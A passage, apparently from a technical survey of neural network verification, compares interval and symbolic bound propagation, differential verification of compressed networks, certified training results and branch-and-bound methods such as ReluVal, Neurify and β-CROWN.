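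In Neurify, Wang and colleagues subtract the outputs' symbolic expressions instead of their final ranges. They subtract the upper expression for a rival class from the lower expression for the correct class, then use a linear solver to check whether the result can be negative. The input terms can cancel, but an unstable hidden neuron can still be counted twice. With Neurify's parallel lines, A is at least 3x/2 + 1 and B is at most x + 1, so the margin is at least x/2, which can be as low as −1/2. If we fold the subtraction into the output weights before bounding the neuron, the lower expression is x/2 + 1, which is at least 1/2.

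| Method | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Subtract plain intervals | [−1, 4] |
| Subtract expressions from parallel lines | [−1/2, 3] |
| Fold, then use parallel lines | [1/2, 2] |
| Fold, then use plain intervals | [1, 2] |

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes y = x + g(x), and y depends on x both directly and through g. Many image classifiers use skip connections. For example, the two CIFAR-100 classifiers in the 2026 competition each have eight such blocks.

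A block's input can be a hidden neuron, such as h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1] again. If the block outputs y = h + g(h), where g(h) = −ReLU(h/2), then y = h − h/2 = h/2 because h is never negative, and the exact range is [0, 1/2]. Plain intervals give [0, 1] + [−1/2, 0] = [−1/2, 1], which is three times as wide. Symbolic intervals in x do no better if they use 0 as the lower line for h, because they bound the two occurrences of h separately.

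At the junction, a bounding method therefore needs to track how both routes depend on h itself. In back-substitution, the coefficient of h is 1 on the skip route and −1/2 on the other. The method must add these before it replaces h with a bound, and then it gets the exact range. A zonotope method must use the same error symbol for h on both routes. If the block adds symbols for its own unstable neurons, these get a coefficient of zero on the skip route.

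This bookkeeping is one reason a tool written for simple stacks of layers may not accept residual networks, which have skip connections. According to Ladner and colleagues, nnenum gained some support for these connections only in 2026.

A skip connection can also turn a comparison into an ordinary output bound. One competition benchmark tests whether a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear function of its inputs. The competition's older file format couldn't express this property, so the benchmark adds a skip connection that carries the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer that makes the comparison.

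### Two networks with the same input

Engineers often compress a trained network, for example by rounding its weights, and want to know that its outputs barely change. In differential verification, they try to prove that |f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the input box, where f is the original network, f′ is the compressed one and ε is a chosen tolerance.

We could merge the two networks, f and f′, into one that outputs f′(x) − f(x) and give it to an ordinary verifier. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried this in *ReluDiff* with two identical copies of a network, whose difference is always zero. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly can't prove the property however long it runs, because it has no way to refine an inconclusive bound. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

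The merged copies share their inputs but not their hidden neurons. If both copies contain ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], the parallel lines bound each output between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The computed bounds on the difference are then −1/2 and 1/2, although the true difference is zero, and later layers can enlarge this error.

### Carrying the difference forward

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in f with the neuron in the same position in f′. The networks therefore need the same layout, although zero weights can represent connections or neurons that compression has removed. The tool bounds each neuron's value and also carries a symbolic bound on the difference between the two neurons in each pair.

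If paired neurons have values n and n′, and their connections to the next layer have weights w and w′, then

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n.

The first term scales the existing difference, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If the weight has barely changed, a wide range for n widens the second term only slightly. For identical networks, both terms are exactly zero in every layer.

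For the ReLU step, let n and n′ be the inputs to two paired ReLUs, and let d = n′ − n. A ReLU never decreases, and it never rises faster than its input, so

min(0, d) ≤ ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n) ≤ max(0, d).

ReluDiff applies this together with what it knows about the two neurons, each of which can be active, inactive or unstable. The nine combinations reduce to these cases:

- If both neurons are active, the difference stays d, and its symbolic expression passes through unchanged.
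- If both are inactive, the difference is 0.
- If only the neuron in f′ is active and the other is inactive, the difference is n′. In the reverse case it is −n.
- If n is active and n′ is unstable, the difference is max(−n, d). If n is unstable and n′ is active, it is min(n′, d).
- If one is inactive and the other unstable, the difference lies between 0 and the largest value of n′, or between 0 and minus the largest value of n.
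- If both are unstable, ReluDiff uses the inequality above and the limits on n and n′.

In the last case, when d can have either sign, the published algorithm uses the largest value of n′ as the upper limit. Paulsen and colleagues note that a tighter limit is valid but that they hadn't yet proved it when they submitted the paper.

The worked example in ReluDiff compares a small network with two hidden layers with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting ReluVal's output ranges for the two networks gives a range of [−25.76, 22.93] for the difference between their outputs. Merging the networks narrows that range only to [−21.36, 19.13], while ReluDiff gets [−0.53, 6.81] in one pass.

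ReluDiff still replaces expressions with numbers whenever a neuron in the pair is unstable. In NeuroDiff, Paulsen and Wang keep linear expressions instead. The inequality says that the output difference lies between −ReLU(−d) and ReLU(d), so it can be relaxed much like a single ReLU with input d. If d ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the lines are

lower line = −l(d − u)/(u − l)

upper line = u(d − l)/(u − l).

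The error now depends on how much the neurons differ, not on how much each one varies. In Paulsen and Wang's example, one pair of neurons has inputs 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ and 2x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ and x₂ in [−2, 2]. The difference between these inputs ranges over [−0.4, 0.4], so the upper line is at most 0.2 too high. Relaxing the two ReLUs separately would give errors of up to 3.8 and 4.

NeuroDiff also gives some of the differences fresh variables. The bounds on the output difference in the example improve as follows:

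| Method | Bound on f′ − f |
|---|---|
| Subtract Neurify's expressions | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff's lines | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff's lines and one fresh variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

### The experiments with ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Both papers use the same 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three digit classifiers and a network that recognizes activities such as walking from smartphone data. For each network f, f′ is a copy with its weights cut from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Every task had a 30-minute limit.

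ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while ReluVal and DeepPoly, run on merged networks, proved 413 and 322. The comparison with ReluVal is more informative because both tools split the input box and use constants at unstable neurons. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluVal checked more than 66 million smaller boxes and ReluDiff about 66,000. The largest digit classifier, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, was harder. When every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255, ReluDiff proved 22 of 100 cases and the other two tools proved none.

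Paulsen and Wang compared NeuroDiff with a version of ReluDiff that they had improved with Neurify's bounds on individual neurons. On ACAS Xu, whose scores span a range of 1, they tightened the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01. NeuroDiff proved 138 of the 143 tasks in their table, and the improved ReluDiff proved 91. On the largest digit classifier, with 24 random pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 tasks and the improved ReluDiff proved 1.

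They also measured the smallest tolerance that one pass could prove on that classifier, averaged over the test images:

| Change allowed per pixel | Improved ReluDiff | With lines only | With fresh variables only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 grey levels | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 8 grey levels | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

At 8 grey levels, fresh variables barely tighten the bound on their own, but they nearly halve it when combined with the lines. This is probably because, without the lines, the next unstable pair replaces the fresh variables with numbers before they can cancel.

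Cutting weights to 16 bits is a mild form of compression, so it suits a method that relies on small differences. Neither paper's experiments cover heavier compression, such as deleting many connections, where paired neurons may differ much more.

### Two runs of one network

The same rules apply when one network runs on two related inputs. The weights are equal, so the term (w′ − w)n disappears, but the difference between the inputs is no longer zero. An example is checking monotonicity, the property that an output never falls when a particular input rises.

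Suppose a network computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which equals ReLU(x) and therefore never falls as x rises. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let a second run use x + t, with t in [0, 0.1]. Computing a plain output range for each run and subtracting them bounds the change in output by [−3.1, 3.2]. Tracking differences through the network instead bounds the change in the first neuron by [0, 0.2] and in the second by [0, 0.1], so the change in output lies in [−0.1, 0.2]. This is far tighter, but the exact range is [0, 0.1], and the small negative part prevents a proof of monotonicity. It appears because the rules treat the two changes as independent, although both neurons switch on at the same x. Such a bound can still be tight enough to prove that two outputs are close, even when it is too loose to prove their order.

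### The ACAS Xu benchmarks of 2026

Until recently, the standard file format for verification problems could not express such properties directly. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge networks beforehand. Merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. It also means the verifier checks a different file from the one that runs in practice.

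Version 2.0 allows several networks in one problem. A declaration can mark one network as equal to another, for repeated runs of the same network, or as isomorphic to another, meaning that the two have the same structure. Verifiers that pair neurons across networks, such as ReluDiff, need this information.

The 2026 competition included two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in the new format, one labelled "isomorphic" and one "monotonic". Each has 50 instances, with an average limit of about 100 seconds. The organizers had not received descriptions of either benchmark when they published the results, so the exact properties are unclear. Ladner and colleagues list results for five of the thirteen tools:

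| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: violations found | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | No result listed | No result listed | 0 | 50 |

All 50 monotonic instances were violated, so a tool could solve them by finding pairs of inputs that violate the property, without any useful bounds. The isomorphic benchmark is a better test of bounding, because 46 of its instances needed a proof. PyRAT's developers credit their zonotopes, which record relations between inputs and networks, for the tool's ability to handle the new kinds of property. None of the five teams describes propagating bounds on the differences between paired neurons, so the results don't show how much that technique would improve current verifiers.

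## How much tighter are symbolic bounds, and when are plain intervals good enough?

In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals removed 85.67% of the overestimation in plain interval bounds. They don't state which networks and input boxes they used, or how they found the exact ranges, either for this figure or for the 59.64% they later gave for Neurify's relaxation.

Symbolic intervals also reduce the amount of splitting. When a bound is inconclusive, ReluVal halves the input box and bounds each half separately, repeating this until it has an answer for every piece. A piece's depth is the number of halvings that produced it. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth by 49.28% and the greatest depth by 42.06%, compared with a version that split boxes but used plain intervals. Since d rounds of halving can produce 2ᵈ pieces, going from depth 20 to depth 10 would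 reduce the maximum number of pieces from about a million to about a thousand. The running time accordingly fell by 99.99%, a factor of about 10,000.

### Output widths on six networks

Szász and Bánhelyi compared output widths directly on six published networks, two of which had been trained on inputs altered to make them fail (adversarial training). The table gives the average output width when each input interval is 0.02 wide. The "error symbols" method adds a symbol for each unstable neuron's relaxation error. The "separate expressions" method keeps a lower and an upper expression without such symbols.

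| Network (layers × neurons) | Plain intervals | Error symbols | Separate expressions | Plain ÷ error symbols | Plain ÷ separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| 3 × 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 | 1.85 | 17 | 5.2 |
| 4 × 1024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 123.84 | 907 | 8.8 |
| 6 × 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 | 2.83 | 439 | 12 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.1) | 96.23 | 0.02 | 3.67 | about 4,800 | 26 |
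| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.3) | 29.60 | 0.01 | 1.36 | about 3,000 | 22 |

Szász and Bánhelyi report an average improvement of about 510 times from error symbols. But the 4 × 1024 network contributes 86% of the total plain width, so the average mostly reflects that network. The last two ratios are also imprecise, because a width printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015.

There is a further reason to be cautious. Szász and Bánhelyi also tested affine arithmetic with what appears to be the same relaxation. The only difference is that they write the error as λ|l|/2 + ελ|l|/2, with ε in [−1, 1], instead of as a symbol ranging from 0 to λ|l|. These forms are algebraically equal, so the widths should agree apart from rounding. They don't, and the gap is much larger when the input intervals are 0.1 wide:

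| Network | Plain intervals | Error symbols | Affine arithmetic | Separate expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 24.31 | 2.50 | 14.14 | 12.83 |
| 3 × 100 | 53.41 | 2.41 | 28.48 | 26.91 |
| 4 × 1024 | 5,385.14 | 4.85 | 843.41 | 2,260.30 |
| 6 × 500 | 315.58 | 0.41 | 131.77 | 101.89 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.1) | 444.36 | 0.10 | 15.67 | 82.27 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.3) | 170.57 | 0.11 | 13.39 | 36.38 |

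On the ordinary 6 × 500 network, the affine width is more than 300 times the width from error symbols, and the paper doesn't explain why. On five of the six networks, the widths from error symbols grow only four- or fivefold when the input intervals become five times as wide, roughly as they would if no ReLU changed state. The affine widths grow 16-fold to almost 700-fold. The smaller figures may therefore leave out some of the relaxation error. If the affine figures are correct, tracking dependencies makes the bounds 5 to 1,600 times tighter on the narrow box but only 1.7 to 28 times tighter on the wide one. The paper gives no exact ranges, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods overestimates.

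Plain intervals are the fastest to compute. On a CPU, bounding the 4 × 1024 network took 0.058 seconds with plain intervals, 0.092 with error symbols and 11.10 with separate expressions. On a GPU, the times were 0.0009, 0.0046 and 0.0064 seconds. These differences hardly matter for a single bound, but they do when training requires millions of bounds.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues measured tightness on digit images by the area under the certified-accuracy curve, as Balauca and colleagues did. This area is roughly proportional to the average perturbation that a method can prove harmless. On a normally trained network, it was 0.73 for plain intervals, 1.76 for symbolic intervals with constants at unstable ReLUs, and 3.36 for CROWN. Carrying expressions through the stable parts of the network thus increased the area by a factor of 2.4,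 and relaxing the unstable ReLUs nearly doubled it again.

### When all paths have the same sign

For two affine layers, plain intervals give exact bounds if and only if, for each input-output pair, all nonzero path weights have the same sign. This is because, for path weights p₁, p₂, …, the exact half-width formula uses |p₁ + p₂ + …| and the plain one uses |p₁| + |p₂| + …, which differ exactly when both signs occur.

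In the steering network, the paths from x have weights 2 and −1, so the condition fails. If the output added the two hidden neurons instead of subtracting them, every path weight would be positive, and plain intervals would give [11, 27] + [5, 11] = [16, 38], the exact range of 3x + 4y.

With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the condition is still sufficient, even if some of them are unstable. To maximize the output, we set each input to its upper limit if its paths are positive and to its lower limit if they are negative. This maximizes every hidden neuron with a positive output weight and minimizes every one with a negative output weight, so all the extremes that plain intervals combine occur at the same input point.

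The condition is very restrictive, though. Suppose no weight is zero. The sign of a path through a hidden neuron is the sign of the weight into the neuron times the sign of the weight out of it. For any two outputs, the weights out of that neuron have either the same sign or opposite signs, regardless of which input the path starts from. The two outputs must therefore respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. In a digit classifier with ten scores, at least five would have to rise or fall together whichever pixel changed. For the same reason, in a network with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, only 99 of the 2,500 input-output signs can be chosen freely.

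### Training on the interval bounds

A network can nearly meet the condition. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the half-width of the exact bounds divided by the half-width of the plain interval bounds, so a tightness of 1 means that plain intervals are exact. Tightness is very low with random initial weights, and it falls further as the network gets wider and deeper. Training on the bounds can raise it.

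Training of this kind belongs to certified training, which aims to produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. With plain intervals, each training step works as follows:

1. Put a box around each training image.
2. Use plain intervals to compute a lower bound on each margin between the correct class and another class.
3. Compute the usual classification loss as if every margin equalled its lower bound.
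4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

The loss penalizes cancellation between paths. Two paths with weights 5 and −4 together have the same effect as one path with weight 1, but they add 9 to the plain half-width instead of 1. Training can therefore lower the loss by removing the cancellation, even if the network's function stays the same. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for affine networks. Under certain conditions on how the weights affect the two half-widths, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box doesn't lower the tightness.

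They also measured the effect on a four-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10. The table includes SABR, which applies plain intervals to a smaller box around an adversarial input. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the class.

| Training method | Largest change per pixel | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
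|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Plain intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | Not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Plain intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Plain intervals are a thousand times too wide at a tightness of 0.001, but only about 2% too wide at 0.977, where a symbolic method can tighten them very little. These values apply to very small boxes, where no ReLU changes state. Mao and colleagues compared these values with the true tightness on larger boxes for a small digit classifier and found an average error of at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

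Adversarial training barely raises tightness, so a network can resist adversarial attacks and still have very loose plain interval bounds. This fits the results of Szász and Bánhelyi, whose two adversarially trained networks gained the most from symbolic bounds.

Width and depth also affect interval-trained networks differently. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and found that certified accuracy on the training images peaked at 7 layers. Widening a 7-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising that accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. They suggest that deeper networks need stronger regularization because tightness at initialization falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on test images only slightly at 2/255, from 55.85% to 56.18% for plain intervals and from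 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) analyzes whether this kind of training reaches a low loss. According to Mao and colleagues, it does with high probability if the network is wide enough.

### What plain intervals cannot certify

Even ideal training can't remove some limits of plain intervals. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, where −2 and 2 should get a negative output and 0 a positive one. All three points could keep their classes at any radius below 1, but at 1 the boxes around them meet. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any shape lets plain intervals certify all three points at every radius below 1.

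Such a network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output changes sign there. Their main theorem shows that if a ReLU network has the same output at both ends of an interval, the plain bound for some interval strictly inside it contains that output. The plain bound for some radius below 1 around the middle point therefore contains 0, and the proof fails.

The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, is robust and classifies all three points correctly at every radius below 1. For the box [−r, r], plain intervals give [1 − 2r, 1], which proves the middle point robust only for r below ½. Symbolic bounds with a linear relaxation prove it for every r below 1. The upper lines for the two ReLUs, (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2, add up to r, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − r, which is exact.

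The theorem doesn't rule out plain intervals at a fixed radius. For a radius of 0.9, they can certify all three points on the network

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Both ReLUs are inactive on [−0.9, 0.9], so the output there is exactly 1. Around −2 and 2, the output is at most −1. As the radius approaches 1, a network built this way needs larger and larger weights.

Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart and their outputs alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1, plain intervals can't certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At radius 0.1, they fail on 25 or more points.

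They present these results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks. That link is uncertain, because image benchmarks test one small radius instead of every radius up to the halfway point between classes. In addition, an earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev shows that ReLU networks with accurate plain bounds can approximate any continuous function.

### Why training on a looser bound can work better

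One might expect tighter bounds to train better networks, because the loss would then be closer to the true worst case. Jovanović and colleagues found the opposite on a digit classifier. They trained and certified it with the same method each time, for pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Tightness on a normally trained network | Certified accuracy after training with the method |
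|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals with constants | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with symbolic intervals gave worse results than training with plain ones in all six combinations of dataset and network tested. Yet for any fixed weights, symbolic intervals certify every image that plain intervals do. If training always found the best weights, the tighter bound could therefore never give a worse result. The difficulty must lie in the search for weights, which follows the slope of the loss in small steps.

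One problem with symbolic bounds is that they can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose two identical neurons compute ReLU(x + w), with x in [−1, 1], and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. If w is slightly below 1, both neurons are unstable, so symbolic intervals replace each with a constant range, and the lower bound on the output is −(1 + w), or almost −2. At w = 1 the neurons become stable, their expressions cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. But below 1 the bound falls as w rises, so gradient steps to raise the bound move w away from the jump. Plain intervals give a much worse bound of −2 at w = 1, but their bound changes continuously with w. CROWN's bounds can also jump where its rule for the lower line switches slopes.

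The parallel lines have no jumps, but they have another problem. Their slope is u/(u − l), where both l and u depend on the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction, plain bounds are piecewise linear in δ, while relaxed bounds become ratios of polynomials in δ. Jovanović and colleagues derive a limit on the degree, which is 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient steps get stuck, although we can't tell from this limit how hard a particular network is to train.

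Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effects of looseness and smoothness separately by widening the plain bounds by a constant before every ReLU. Certified accuracy was 85.4% with a constant of 0.01 and 80.0% with a constant of 1, so looseness alone doesn't help. They then let the added width jump between 0 and 1 as the weights changed, which made the bounds tighter than a constant of 1 did. Certified accuracy fell to 57.0% when the jumps were very frequent but was 81.8% when they were few, which suggests that tightness does help when the loss remains smooth enough.

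### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Current methods mostly combine plain intervals with adversarial training. SABR does this by choosing a small box, and MTL-IBP by taking a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same procedure and budget in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The table shows each method's accuracy followed by its certified accuracy, using the configuration with the highest certified accuracy among those listed in the paper.

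| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Handwritten digits, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% | 98.52% / 94.00% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% | 97.94% / 93.25% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% | 98.75% / 93.55% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% | 98.66% / 93.73% |

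At the larger perturbations, plain intervals certify as much as any newer method, though with lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Progress there has been slow. A plain interval method had reached 34.97% certified accuracy at 8/255 by 2021, and the best result in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark of certified training, was 35.41%. At 2/255 the newer methods are clearly better. CROWN-IBP also beats plain intervals there by about five points, so training on looser bounds isn't always better.

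These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they used separate images for this instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

Plain intervals that work well for training may not be enough for the final proof. Kaulen and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also quote earlier results for an MTL-IBP network trained for 2/255, on which bounds without splitting certified 51.35% of images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. For 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so the complete verifier added very little.

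The guarantees greatly reduce ordinary accuracy on photographs. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at above 95%. The certified networks above reach about 80% at 2/255 and at most 55% at 8/255. Some of this difference may come from architecture, since the best standard results use a different one. On handwritten digits, the certified networks classify about 98% to 99% of images correctly.

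Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the accuracy lost by training on interval bounds. They use distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another one, called the teacher. Both use an adversarially trained teacher, which is more accurate but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) has the new network imitate the teacher's last hidden layer while training on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has it imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead, and reports up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than from imitating hidden layers in the same setup.

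## What can be done when the bounds are still too loose?

A bound that is too loose on a whole input box may be tight enough on each half. When a bound is inconclusive, most verifiers therefore split the problem into cases, much as ReluVal does, and keep splitting until they have settled every case. Researchers call this branch and bound.

### Splitting the input box

In the steering network, plain interval propagation gives the bound [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 20. Wang and colleagues show that one cut tightens it to [2, 20], which is enough. We get this result by cutting the range of y, [1, 5], at its midpoint:

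1. For y in [1, 3], the hidden neurons lie in [11, 21] and [5, 9], so the output lies in [2, 16].
2. For y in [3, 5], they lie in [17, 27] and [7, 11], so the output lies in [6, 20].
3. Every input belongs to one of the two halves, so the output always lies in [2, 20].

If we cut x at 5 instead, the halves give [1, 20] and [2, 21], and the property remains unproved, so it matters which input we cut.

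Suppose we cut every input's range into N equal pieces. Wang and colleagues show that the overestimation that remains is at most

2L·w(X)/N,

where w(X) is the width of the widest input range and L is a constant such that, on any smaller box, the plain output interval is at most L times as wide as the box's widest side. The reason is simple. Each small box has sides of at most w(X)/N, so its output interval is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That interval contains at least one value that the network really takes, so it can stick out beyond the exact range by at most L·w(X)/N at either end.

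For the steering network, L is 7 and w(X) is 4, so the formula allows an overestimation of up to 56/N. The actual overestimation is 12/N, because the small boxes together give the interval [6 − 6/N, 16 + 6/N]. Doubling N halves this error but never eliminates it. Splitting with plain intervals can prove that the output stays below 16.01, but it can't prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 16.

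If each of d input ranges is split into N parts, covering the original box takes Nᵈ small boxes. (The formula printed in the ReluVal paper combines only N of them, which is enough only if d is 1.) For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, halving the error takes 32 times as many boxes, and N = 10 takes 100,000. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, even N = 2 takes about 10²³⁶.

ReluVal needs far fewer boxes than this because it splits one input at a time and stops splitting a box once it has settled the property there. Symbolic intervals reduce the number further, because they eliminate overestimation on any box where every ReLU is stable, while with plain intervals it only shrinks gradually as the boxes get smaller. Small boxes often meet this condition, so most of the later splits fall near the boundaries between the function's linear pieces.

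### Choosing the input and avoiding cuts

To choose which input to cut, ReluVal estimates how strongly each one affects the output. Working backwards from the output, it computes an interval for the derivative with respect to each input. An active ReLU has derivative 1, an inactive one has derivative 0, and an unstable one contributes the interval [0, 1]. ReluVal multiplies the largest possible size of each derivative by the width of that input's range, and cuts the input with the largest product. In the steering network, the derivatives are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the widths are 2 and 4, so the products are 2 and 8. ReluVal would therefore cut y, which is the cut that works. According to Wang and colleagues, this rule reduced the running time by up to 96% compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order.

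The derivatives can also make a cut unnecessary. If the interval for a derivative doesn't contain both positive and negative values, the output only rises or only falls with that input, so the output's minimum and maximum are at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal then replaces the range with its two end values. Both derivatives in the steering network are positive, so the minimum is at x = 4, y = 1 and the maximum at x = 6, y = 5. Running the network at these points gives the exact range, [6, 16], without any cuts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this check saved 17% of the running time, much less than the rule for choosing inputs did. A derivative usually has a fixed sign only on boxes that are already small.

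Splitting also helps to find violations. ReluVal runs the network at the midpoint of each inconclusive box, and if the output violates the property, that midpoint is a counterexample. Wang and colleagues compared this with a standard gradient-based attack on 40 violated ACAS Xu properties. The attack, started from 50 random inputs, found counterexamples for 24 of the properties, while ReluVal found them for all 40.

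ReluVal can also map the unsafe part of a box. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces and located all the violations at distances above 6,402.

### ReluVal against Reluplex

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is 200 times as fast as Reluplex on average, but the results vary greatly between properties. The first ten properties in the table come from Katz and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues added the other five. A ">" marks properties on which Reluplex timed out.

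| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | >30× |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1× |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2× |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32× |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107× |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729× |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | >9× |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069× |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7× |
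| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165× |
| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158× |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580× |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | >1,166× |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | >598× |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36× |

The paper doesn't explain how the figure of 200 was calculated. The median speedup is 107. In total time across all fifteen properties, ReluVal was at least 8.5 times as fast. It spent two thirds of its total time on the second property, where there was almost no speedup. Some of the speedup probably also comes from hardware, because ReluVal can bound many boxes at once on different processor cores, while solvers like Reluplex are hard to parallelize.

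### Splitting a neuron by its sign

A verifier can split an unstable ReLU instead of an input range, treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, where z is the ReLU's input. The ReLU outputs 0 in the first case and z in the second, so it is linear in both and needs no relaxation. The method is complete because splitting every unstable ReLU leaves only linear programs, but each split can double the number of cases.

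Splitting on a neuron usually leaves a region that is not a box. Suppose z = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The active case is the triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. It touches all four sides of the square, so the smallest box around it is the original one. Concretizing the active neuron's expression, x₁ + x₂, over that box gives a minimum of −2, although the expression is never negative in this case. To avoid this, the bound has to take the split condition into account.

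Neurify does this with a linear solver. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. Among the unstable neurons, choose the one whose input has the largest estimated effect on the output.
2. For each sign of that input, give the solver the input box, the sign condition and the relaxed expressions for the outputs, and ask whether they allow a violation.
3. If neither case allows one, the property holds.
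4. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the solver returns. If the output breaks the property, this input is a counterexample.
5. If it doesn't, the relaxation caused the apparent violation, so split another neuron.

β-CROWN, a method from 2021, builds the condition into the bound itself and needs no solver. To find a lower bound for an expression e(x) in the case z(x) ≥ 0, it chooses a number β ≥ 0 and computes the minimum of

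e(x) − β·z(x)

over the whole box. In this case β·z(x) is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the expression, and the minimum is a sound bound for any β ≥ 0. For z ≤ 0, the method adds β·z(x) instead. In the example, e and z are both x₁ + x₂, so the expression becomes (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂), and its minimum over the box is −2|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −2, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact.

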